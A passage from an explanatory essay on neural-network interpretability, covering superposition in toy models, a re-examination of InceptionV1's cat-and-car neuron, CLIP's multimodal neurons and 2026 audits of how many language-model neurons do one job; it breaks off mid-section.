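Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i, whose direction is wᵢ, as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / [(wᵢ · w₁)² + (wᵢ · w₂)² + …]

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i. Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and falls as others overlap with it. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4. The five capacities sum to 2, the number of dimensions, and no arrangement can exceed this total.

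Suppose a network's total capacity is fixed and more capacity for any feature always lowers the loss. In the best allocation, all features with fractional capacity have the same marginal benefit, meaning that a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each. If two of them differed, moving capacity from one to the other would lower the loss. Features whose marginal benefit is above this shared level even at full capacity get a whole dimension, and those whose marginal benefit is below it even at zero capacity get nothing.

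Scherlis and colleagues worked out exactly which features share dimensions in a network that must output a weighted sum of squared features with too few neurons. The result depends on the features' kurtosis k, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. Let λ be the importance above which a feature gets a whole dimension. Features with importance below 2λ/(k − 1) get no dimension, and those in between share dimensions.

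For a feature that is active with probability p and then takes any value from −1 to 1 with equal probability, k is 1.8/p. At p = 0.01, k is 180, so features share dimensions if their importance is between about λ/90 and λ. At p = 0.5, k is 3.6 and the range narrows to between 0.77λ and λ. When k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions, and each gets a whole dimension or none.

On this account, packing affects features of middling importance, so a shortage of space is a less likely explanation when a unit responds to two concepts that both matter a great deal for the network's predictions. However, how features are grouped depends on the architecture. The ReLU network formed small separate groups, while the network with squared activations formed one large block of features that could all interfere with one another.

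### Collisions with room to spare

Features can also share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, trained networks much like the one above, but with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations. The penalty favours representing each feature with as few neurons as possible.

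Each feature starts with small random weights on every neuron. Let s be the sum of the squares of its weights. If we ignore interference from other features, a positive weight v changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − s)v − λ

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is larger for larger weights, but the second is the same for all of them. If s is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, a weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02 and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. Weights below 0.1 therefore die out. As s approaches 1 this threshold rises, until only one neuron is left, usually the one that had the largest weight by luck at the start.

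If each feature's neuron is effectively drawn at random from m neurons, any two features will land on the same one with probability 1/m. The expected number of colliding pairs is then

n(n − 1) / 2m

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is 4,950 / 1,000, or about 5 collisions. If the two features have weights of the same sign, they interfere, and the larger weight drives the smaller one off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, as it did for rivers and dentistry, and both features stay. So about half of the collisions survive, leaving two or three mixed neurons. Lecomte and colleagues tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and found that the number of mixed neurons was close to n²/4m, which falls from 64 to 4 over that range.

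This supports only a limited conclusion because the surviving features sit at opposite ends of a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative. An ordinary ReLU neuron has no negative end, but the gated neurons of recent language models do, so this kind of sharing would appear in them as one concept at each end. If we count the two ends separately, as Cammarata does, each end has a single function.

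The training data also contained only one feature at a time, so a collision with opposite signs never increased the loss. If two features sometimes appeared together, they would partly cancel, and separating them would lower the loss. How much this matters depends on how often unrelated features appear at the same token in real text, which is probably very rare for most pairs.

The choice of initialization can also reduce mixing. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks whose neurons started with a negative bias developed many single-feature neurons, even when there were fewer neurons than features, with no increase in loss. So we can't predict how mixed neurons will be from a shortage of neurons alone.

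### When features are correlated

The calculation for rivers and dentistry assumed that the two appear independently. The next table gives the loss if they never appear together, or always do. It also adds a third arrangement of the weights, in which both features have weight 1/√2, so the network represents only their sum and divides it equally between the two outputs. Each feature is still active with probability 0.01, and the offsets are zero.

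| Weights | Never together | Independent | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one (1 and 0) | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Opposite (1 and −1) | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| Merged (1/√2 and 1/√2) | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |

Opposite directions suit features that exclude one another. For features that always come together, merging costs a quarter as much as the alternatives. Elhage and colleagues observed the same preferences in training. Their networks put correlated features at right angles if there was room, placed them close together if there wasn't, and merged them when space was tighter still. (An SAE with too small a dictionary can merge correlated features in a similar way, which is called feature hedging.)

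Real text has much richer correlations than these pairs. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a compressing network on records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block of Wikipedia text. They knew the true features, which were the words themselves, and the correlations came from real writing. Interference was useful in this network. The presence of "December" helped it recover "Christmas", because the two words often occur together and have overlapping directions. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

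The word "Beatles" was too rare to get anything like its own dimension, and the network could barely reconstruct it when it appeared alone. But in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words present improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative offset and the ReLU suppressed the false signal for it.

This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Giving d features separate directions of length one takes a total squared weight of d, while projecting them onto m shared dimensions takes only m. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours it. Prieto and colleagues found clear clusters of words on the same topic at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

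A direction that responds to both "December" and "Christmas" falls somewhere between incidental sharing and a shared abstraction. The words overlap because the network has too few dimensions to represent every feature separately, but these particular words overlap because each is evidence for the other, and what we learn from one often applies to the other. The choice of which features overlap is most arbitrary among uncorrelated features, so we should expect combinations like rivers and dentistry there.

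### Telling the explanations apart

When a neuron responds to two concepts, results from the toy models suggest four things to check to find out why.

| Check | Lack of space | Chance collision | Shared abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often both concepts are present at once | Rarely, if the features aren't merged | Rarely | No particular rate |
| Whether a second training run pairs them too | Only if correlations favour that pair | Almost never | Usually, if both runs learn the abstraction |
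| Whether other units tell the concepts apart | They must, for accurate predictions | They must, unless the sign does | Not needed for the common use |
| What a wider layer does to the pair | Separates it, if no new features fill the space | Makes such pairs rarer, in proportion to width | Keeps it, perhaps alongside more specific units |

Rare co-occurrence is weak evidence that two concepts sharing a unit are unrelated, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Two independent features that each appear at one token in 1,000 will coincide at one in a million. The cases of a real abstraction may also exclude one another, as when a neuron for months fires on "January" and "August", which are never the same token. Frequent co-occurrence is more useful as evidence, because if two concepts often appear together and the network still predicts well, we have reason to doubt that it packed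 them into one unit as unrelated features.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This could be because concepts in superposition rarely occur together or, more simply, because few neurons mix unrelated concepts.

A second training run is a strong test for chance collisions. With 1,000 neurons, a pair that collided in the first run has a 1/1,000 chance of colliding again, so we would expect about 0.005 recurrences among the original five pairs. A second run is a much weaker test for superposition. Elhage and colleagues considered comparing models as a way to detect polysemantic neurons, but warned that correlations strongly influence which features end up together.

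In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers with a narrow middle layer and computed adversarial attacks, small changes to the input that make a network give the wrong answer. The best attack on these networks depends on how their features overlap, so an attack built for one network should work on another only if both arrange their features similarly. The success rate of attacks transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the inputs pushed the networks towards the same arrangement.

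If a pairing disappears in a second training run, we have good evidence that it was incidental, provided the second network represents both concepts. If the pairing recurs, we have ruled out chance but not packing guided by correlations.

The most distinctive prediction concerns the role of other units, because it includes a specific error. Suppose one neuron responds to rivers and dentistry, and another to rivers and recipes. A later neuron that fires only when both are active can pick out rivers. But a passage about a dentist's favourite recipes also activates both, so the network should treat it slightly as if it were about rivers. This is the same error as the phantom feature B in the pentagon. If the first neuron instead represented things that span a gap, we would have no reason to expect this error. However, the test requires knowing which other neurons share the features, which is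 hard to find out in a large model.

Widening the layer distinguishes superposition from shared abstractions best when the set of features is fixed. In the word experiment, the months moved towards right angles as Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, while the Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer. Even the packing guided by correlations therefore did not last as the layer widened. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, wider networks also had more single-feature neurons.

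A language model has a nearly endless supply of rare facts to learn. Elhage and colleagues found that when features greatly outnumber dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the network represents, so each dimension stays as crowded as before. A particular pair of features may still separate, since the more important features can now get dimensions of their own, but the overall share of mixed units may not fall. We should therefore follow individual pairs of concepts when comparing models of different widths.

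### From toy models to language models

Some overlap in large models is mathematically unavoidable. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, while its vocabulary has more than 128,000 tokens. The vectors the model uses to score those tokens therefore can't all be at right angles.

But the overlaps can be far smaller than in the pentagon. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, or 0.016, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. These small overlaps add up when many features are active. With 100 other features of similar strengths and random directions, the combined interference is about √100 / 64, or 0.16. The toy models therefore explain why interference limits packing better than they indicate how severe it is between any two features.

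Some indirect evidence also comes from the network's last step, which uses the residual stream to score tokens. Shi and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues (2025), who predicted from a toy model that heavy superposition would make the loss fall in inverse proportion to a network's width. In open-weight language models, the part of the loss that depends on width fell roughly as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. But this analysis treated tokens as the features and covered only the last step, so it isn't evidence about what neurons in the middle layers do.

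Those neurons compute new features as well as storing old ones, and the case for packing may be weaker there. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about this. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had also mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

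Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the unmixed task. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises one large error far more than several small ones, it packed features together. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. Squared error had favoured packing when the task was to copy the rivers and dentistry features, so we can't simply carry that result over to neurons that compute, and language models train on yet another loss.

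Linsefors, who doubts that there is superposition among MLP neurons, also notes that VPD, a method that divides a model's weights into components, found fewer active components in the MLPs than there were neurons. If many features were packed into the neurons, we would expect more components. This argument depends on VPD finding all the components that matter. Cammarata also rejects superposition as the explanation for the mixed neurons in the image network InceptionV1, which helped make the idea popular, and attributes them mainly to faults in the network's architecture and to weak tools.

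According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

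## When an apparent mixture has a common property: the cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (4e:55). InceptionV1 is a 2014 image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The neuron fires on cats and cars, and for years it was the standard example of a network using one neuron for unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had worked on the original analysis, re-examined the neuron and concluded that it detects a single shape.

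### The argument for a mixture

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, considered whether the neuron might respond to something that cats and cars have in common, and decided that it didn't. Their argument has five steps:

1. The neuron fires strongly on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.
2. Feature visualization produces a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.
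3. Everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron fire more.
4. If the neuron detected a common property, the images would show that property instead.
5. So the neuron responds to several unrelated things.

The images in step 2 come from a version of feature visualization that generates several pictures at once and pushes them to differ. Otherwise, the method tends to return much the same picture every time, and a researcher could miss the cars.

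Olah and colleagues don't state step 4, but the conclusion depends on it, and another of their examples casts doubt on that step. Earlier layers of InceptionV1 detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, and a later neuron responds to either. Varied visualizations of this later neuron could easily show left-facing heads in some pictures and right-facing heads in others, yet they counted it as a genuine detector with several cases. It helped that people already have the concept of a dog's head, while they had no ready-made word for what a cat's face shares with the front of a car.

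Step 3 is true, but it doesn't rule out that 4e:55 detects a shape. Suppose it does, and one of the earlier neurons that feed it responds to cats' ears. Whiskers and fur may excite that earlier neuron too. Adding them to the picture would then make 4e:55 fire more, even if the shape is what drives it in real photographs.

Whether the neuron mixed unrelated features mattered because Olah and colleagues wanted to explain networks by tracing the connections between neurons. They pointed out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which nobody can examine individually.

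### A car feature among the dogs

The other main example in *Zoom In* is a circuit, a group of connected neurons. Layer 4c contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. This neuron feeds a number of neurons in the next layer that seem to be mainly dog detectors, rather than another car neuron, as one might expect.

Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the mixing was "in some sense, deliberate". The network had a clean car neuron and then mixed its signal with something else, so a failure to learn the difference between cars and dogs would not explain the mixed neurons. They suggested that mixing saved neurons for more important tasks, and that later layers could still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appeared in the same picture. They called this superposition.

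If this explanation is right, and the network stores "car" as a pattern across several dog neurons, something in a later layer must detect that pattern. A later neuron could do this by firing only when a particular set of dog neurons is active together, a set that no ordinary picture of a dog would activate. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network detects that combination. He adds that this was the only circuit of its kind that he and Olah ever showed, that he never saw another, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second.

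That removes most of this example's support for superposition, because if nothing in the network reads the car feature from the pattern, the pattern doesn't store that feature in a way the network can use. But it doesn't explain why a car neuron would excite dog neurons at all.

### V shapes and front views

Cammarata says earlier researchers misread both the cat-and-car neuron and the dog neurons, largely because of their tools. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes how he re-examined them.

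The main change was to feature visualization. An optimiser that can alter a picture freely will find shortcuts to a high activation, and because ImageNet has many pictures of cats and dogs, whiskers and fur are easy ones. Cammarata's team adjusted the constraints on the optimiser so that the picture had to excite the neuron by the same route through the earlier layers as real photographs do. They also looked at both what raises and what lowers the neuron's value.

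With these changes, 4e:55 looked like a detector of V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the pointed front of a car and the V-shaped plume from a fireboat all raised its value, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it. Another Chinese report, DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), adds that Cammarata examined the neuron's connections to earlier and later neurons.

The flames and fireboats are the best evidence of a common property, because they are neither cats nor cars. We would not expect a neuron that merely mixed those two subjects to respond to them. The round shapes are weaker evidence. Neurons in InceptionV1 end in a ReLU, so "round" is not a second signal, as it could be at the negative end of a gated neuron. The fact that round things inhibit the neuron is still informative, but a cat detector might also have learned to reject rounder faces, since much of the network's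 task is telling one animal from another.

The description is suspect because it came after the pictures. If foxes, flames and fireboats suggested "V shape" to someone, those pictures can't also be used to test it. The adjusted constraints are another concern, because if a researcher keeps tuning a method until its images make sense, the fact that they make sense is weak evidence. "V shape" also has to account for the cat legs from 2020. Two legs seen from the front can form an upside-down V, but a description loose enough to include that will fit many other things.

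Olah and colleagues themselves set a high standard for claims of this sort. They gave seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons in layer 3b detect curves, and each kind has a counterpart for 4e:55.

| Evidence | What it showed for curve detectors | What to expect if 4e:55 detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Curves | V shapes without fur or chrome |
| Real images | Strong responses to curves, weaker ones to imperfect curves | Strong responses to V outlines on any object, weak ones to cats with folded ears |
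| Synthetic images | Responses to drawn curves, but not to straight lines or sharp corners | Responses to a plain drawn V |
| Rotation | As the curve turns, one neuron stops firing and the next one starts | Weaker responses as the V turns |
| Incoming weights | A readable method for detecting curves | Excitation from pairs of slanting edges, inhibition from round shapes |
| Use by later neurons | Input to detectors of circles and spirals | Input to detectors of things with a V outline |
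| Weights set by hand | A close imitation of the original neuron | A neuron that responds to cats and cars without any weights specific to either |

The plain drawn V is the most informative of these tests because it has no fur, whiskers or headlights. A cat with folded ears is nearly as informative, because a V-shape detector should respond to it weakly, while a cat-or-car neuron should respond strongly.

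Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute. That seems too harsh in the case of 4e:55, since the V-shape account makes definite predictions about pictures nobody has chosen yet. But it is fair to ask for more than a good description before reversing a conclusion that Cammarata once thought equally well supported. DeepTech深科技 noted in mid-October that nobody had independently replicated the results.

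Even if the V shape is real, 4e:55 is a shared abstraction only if the network also uses that shape in the same way for cats and cars. For example, a later neuron for tabby cats and another for sports cars could both use the V as evidence, with the first combining it with fur and the second with metal. 4e:55 would then supply an outline for recognising both objects, which would make it a shared abstraction, though a simpler one than "cat" or "car".

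There is better evidence about how the network uses the dog neurons. Cammarata's team traced gradients through the circuit, measuring how much a small change in one value alters later values, and then ablated parts of it. They concluded that the neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. According to 雷峰网, ImageNet has many more pictures of dogs than of cars, so a visualization of "symmetrical thing seen from the front" nearly always shows a dog. The signal from a car passes through these neurons, which add the information that the car is facing forwards, and then goes on to separate circuits for recognising cars and dogs.

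This interpretation also explains why a car neuron would excite these neurons. Ablation can test it. If the neurons detect front views, removing them should make the network worse at recognising dogs and cars seen head-on, but leave its performance on side views mostly unchanged. If they are dog detectors that happen to respond to cars too, removing them should make the network worse at recognising dogs from every angle.

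### Less room and a newer architecture

Even if two famous cases were misread, the hypothesis they illustrated could still be true of other neurons, so Cammarata also tried to create the conditions under which packing should appear. He cut layer 3b of InceptionV1, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connections that would let information bypass it, so all the image information available to later layers had to pass through those 10 neurons.

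The 48-fold cut produced ten units, each broader than the original neurons but still comprehensible. If a shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary packing, all ten should have been incomprehensible mixtures. One responded to curves and rings in general and replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles. Two others covered round shapes that had previously needed a more elaborate set of neurons.

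This is good evidence that networks can respond to a shortage of neurons by becoming less specific. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because the toy models predict something similar here. Elhage and colleagues' networks packed unrelated features together only when the features were rare, and curves are very common in photographs. The networks also merged features that tended to occur together, as curves at neighbouring angles do on round objects. A stricter test would shrink a layer whose features are numerous, rare and unrelated, such as the names of people in a language model. It would also help to know how much accuracy the network lost, since a layer of ten neurons can avoid mixing unrelated features by discarding most of the information in the image.

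InceptionV1's last layer had seemed hopeless because researchers could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata trained an improved network of no greater size on the same data and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies this network as a ConvNeXt, a more recent design with residual connections. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible throughout. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

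The amount of data and the size of the network stayed the same, so a simple shortage of parameters can't explain why the old last layer was so confusing. Cammarata's explanation is that architectural faults caused the later layers to "overflow". This also concedes that the original network's late layers are messy, and they remain so when he retrains it. He followed the least legible neurons he could find there and saw them expand to neighbouring features rather than pick up features at random.

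There are two reasons to be careful with the 99–100% figure. First, "easily interpretable" is a judgement, and the person judging had a hypothesis. Second, the networks had equal numbers of parameters, but not necessarily equal numbers of neurons. The standard ConvNeXt block widens to four times its normal width in the middle, so the newer network may have had more neurons to spread its features over.

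Residual connections also mean that a layer only adds to a running total, so it no longer has to pass on everything that later layers need. If packing still occurs, it may have moved from the neurons into the residual stream, where a count of legible neurons would not detect it. Linsefors, for example, expects to find packing there.

雷峰网 also mentions that features extracted by an SAE responded several times more broadly than the network's own neurons, and suggests that the SAE's output may be an artefact of the tool. Breadth alone doesn't show this, because a latent for all curves would also be broader than a neuron for curves at a single angle, and it would still be a good abstraction. But the finding does mean that we shouldn't assume a learned dictionary gives narrower units than the neurons it came from.

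### Chains of related concepts

Cammarata's general explanation for the remaining polysemanticity is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds others, each of which can lead to more. The main example is the neuron that went from the letters "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Unlike in superposition, the neuron adds each new concept because it is close to something the neuron already detects.

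An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a neuron takes a dot product with its input and fires when the result exceeds 0.5, and the inputs "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" are unit vectors in a plane, each 40° from the next.

| Direction of the neuron's input vector | "iy" | "diy" | "do it yourself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along "iy", early in training | 1 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Along "diy", later in training | 0.77 | 1 | 0.77 |

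At first the neuron fires on "iy" and "diy" but not on "do it yourself". If firing on "diy" helps the network predict the next word, training will strengthen the neuron's response to everything that characterises "diy", including its meaning. The neuron's input vector turns towards "diy", which brings it close enough to "do it yourself" for that phrase to activate the neuron as well. "iy" and "do it yourself" are still 80° apart, so they have almost nothing in common.

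The final activations on the two ends would not reveal any of this, because a neuron whose input vector lies halfway between two unrelated, perpendicular features gives 0.71 for each, close to the chain's 0.77 for each. But a chain should also have a natural intermediate case that activates the neuron at least as strongly as the ends do, and saved copies of the network from different stages of training should show "do it yourself" joining only after "diy". Cammarata has watched neurons grow in this way over training and says that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

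Without such checks, chains are too easy to invent. For the earlier hypothetical neuron that fires on river crossings and dentistry, one could say that rivers contain water, water contains fluoride, fluoride is in toothpaste, and dentists recommend toothpaste. If the neuron had developed this way, it should fire on drinking water and toothpaste, and it should have started to do so before it fired on dentistry. If it fires on nothing in between, the chain does not explain the neuron.

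A real chain has no property that runs from one end to the other, so it may not count as one abstraction. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar observation about the word "game". Card games resemble board games and board games resemble some ball games, but he could find nothing that all games have in common. He compared the concept to a thread whose strength comes from overlapping fibres. People still use the word "game" successfully, so the lack of a common property doesn't by itself rule out treating a chain as one abstraction.

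The neuron's output vector is the same for every link, so the difficulty is in how later layers use it. A vector that raises the probability of "kit" and "project" is useful after both "diy" and "do it yourself", but useless or harmful after the first letters of "Riyadh" unless later neurons use the context to correct for it. The response to "iy" may be a leftover from early training that does too little damage for training to remove it.

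What we learn from one link also carries over only to nearby cases, so the whole chain fails as an abstraction, though the part from "diy" to "do it yourself" may pass. Recursive generalization is therefore a third category. The grouping isn't arbitrary, because its history explains it, but we can't treat a high activation as evidence of one property.

The links can also be looser than in the "iy" example. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers, then extends to other yellow things because of the colour, to round things because of the shape, to dogs because they run in fields of flowers, and finally to broccoli. The step to dogs depends on what happens to appear together in photographs. It resembles the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" in Prieto and colleagues' word experiment, which came from packing guided by correlations. Testing a larger network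 may not distinguish the two explanations either, because with more room Cammarata's neurons became more specific and Prieto and colleagues' overlaps mostly loosened.

### A clear case of sharing

A much easier case comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. OpenAI reported in 2021 that one CLIP neuron responds to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of the character, photographs of spiders and an image of the word "spider". OpenAI compared this neuron to the "Halle Berry" neurons that neuroscientists had found in people, which respond to photographs and sketches of the actor and to her written name.

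In pixels, a photograph of a man in a red suit has less in common with the printed word "spider" than a cat's face has with the front of a car. But nobody took this neuron for a mixture, because the common property is obvious to anyone who knows the character. Whether a unit looks polysemantic thus depends partly on which concepts the observer brings along. (The live spider is arguably an offshoot, related to the character by name and costume. Cammarata traces the idea of recursive generalization to a little-noticed subsection of the same research.)

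OpenAI also had evidence about how CLIP uses its neurons. Another neuron in CLIP responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Forcing this finance neuron to fire made the model classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank. Text in a photograph, even handwritten text, could often mislead CLIP in the same way. So the neuron's signal has the same effect whether it comes from an object or from writing, as we would expect of a shared abstraction. This property leads to errors when someone adds misleading text, but it was presumably helpful in training, since pictures with dollar signs tend to have captions about money.

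A grouping can be harmful even when its members share a property. OpenAI found a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The second neuron repeats a failure of earlier photo-tagging systems that OpenAI considers unacceptable. A researcher might well find a visual property that explains this neuron, but the explanation would not make the network's treatment of people acceptable.

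### From image networks to language models

InceptionV1 and its successors are convenient to study partly because their task is small. They choose between 1,000 categories, and the layer that feeds this choice in InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons, roughly one per category. A language model has to represent far more people, places, idioms and programming languages than any layer has neurons, so there should be more pressure for unrelated features to share neurons. If each neuron in an image classifier's last layer has one clear meaning, that is therefore weak evidence that the same is true in language models.

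Cammarata's essay extends its claim to language models, with an estimate that about 90% of neuron ends have one main job, and much of the criticism was about that step. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture of interpretability. A researcher could agree with both remarks and still accept everything Cammarata says about 4e:55, including the V shape.

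The critics made their complaint about evidence in October, before Tigges and colleagues published the companion paper on language models in November. That paper answers part of the complaint, but its measurements of how few neurons matter on each token all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurements on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they had to keep rose about twentyfold.

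So even if every neuron had one clear job, explaining a single prediction would involve many more of them in a larger model. Cammarata acknowledges that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. CLIP is an early example of why they might. It could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but OpenAI searched for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one. The model's representation of the city also didn't seem to break down into neurons for simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". OpenAI suspected that the model represented San Francisco as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated form.

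## Audits of neurons in language models: how many do one job

The first counts found very few understandable neurons in language models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative ends of gated neurons) in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

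Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change, but the standard for success has also changed, and it differs between the 2026 audits. Some researchers look at the texts that make a neuron fire, some trace which other neurons it works with, and some examine what it contributes to the output. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) notes that explaining what activates a neuron and explaining how it affects the output require different tests. A neuron that fires on texts about both rivers and dentistry could therefore be counted as having two jobs in one audit and one job in another.

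### Counting by input

Cammarata classifies about 7% of the poles in Qwen3-32B as having two related jobs and 2–4% as not yet understood. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons with two poles each, or about 3.3 million poles, so about 65,000 to 130,000 would not yet be understood. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

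"One main job" is a looser standard than a shared abstraction. Many of the 90% also have small, related jobs, so a neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" might count as having one job even though its furthest cases have nothing in common. A more direct estimate of incidental sharing comes from the relatively small sets of neurons that Cammarata examined more closely, where about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by strong activations.

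Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles will have one job in only 0.9² = 81% of neurons, and those two jobs may be unrelated. A pole can also combine two different situations, because g · x and u · x can each be positive or negative. If g · x is −1 and u · x is −10, the activation is about −0.27 × −10 = 2.7, which puts it at the positive pole with the cases where both products are positive. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for analysing gated neurons, distinguish the four combinations of signs and report that some have quite different functions.

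The share of neurons that appear to do one job also depends on how many weak activations one includes. Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose its highest activation is 40, and among 10,000 tokens it exceeds 20 on 10, all about the *Titanic*, and lies between 4 and 20 on another 290, about other ships and engines. Every token above half the maximum is then about the *Titanic*, but only 10 of the 300 tokens in the top 3% are. Cammarata finds that weak activations mostly add related subjects, so a lower threshold would reclassify many neurons with one job as having several related jobs, but few as arbitrary mixtures.

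### Counting by circuit

Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's firings by how the network produces and uses them. They call the earlier and later neurons involved in a firing its subcircuit. They then cluster similar subcircuits into modes. Two firings can belong to the same mode even if the texts that trigger them have different subjects.

A simplified example uses only the earlier neurons. The numbers are invented and give each one's contribution to the firing of our bridge neuron.

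| Passage | Neuron for spans | Neuron for rivers | Neuron for dentistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone bridge | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dental bridge | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Toothache | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The cosine between the rows for the two bridge passages is 0.88, and between the dental bridge and the toothache it is 0.35. The two bridges form one mode by circuit and the toothache forms another, even though the dental bridge and the toothache share a subject.

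Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single mode or one whose causal effect far outweighs the rest. The other neurons have only a few modes each. Counting modes comes closer than any count of inputs to testing whether the network uses a neuron in the same way for all its concepts. But "most" is a weaker result than 90%, and the number of modes depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one.

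Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their examples include a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. A separate mode means that the network produces or uses the two kinds of firing differently, even if a person could easily connect them because Colorado has tornadoes and the two words are spelled alike. Such a mode contributes little to the neuron's total effect because it is rare, though it may matter a great deal when it occurs.

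One audit tested whether short descriptions capture what neurons do by having AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. A judge model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. A neuron that responds to unrelated things could do just as well, because a description like "fires on river crossings and on dentistry" would be enough for the judge to predict its firing, and random text is seldom about either. To find out whether a neuron detects bridges in particular, the judge would have to distinguish passages about bridges from passages about ferries or dental fillings.

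They also ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model simulated token by token from the description alone. This undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could undo in the test. A model also used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons. It doesn't rule out other jobs, because a passage can make a neuron fire that strongly by triggering just one of them.

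### Reading what a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by its output vector. In an early or middle layer, that vector is hard to interpret directly because later layers transform what the neuron adds. So they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

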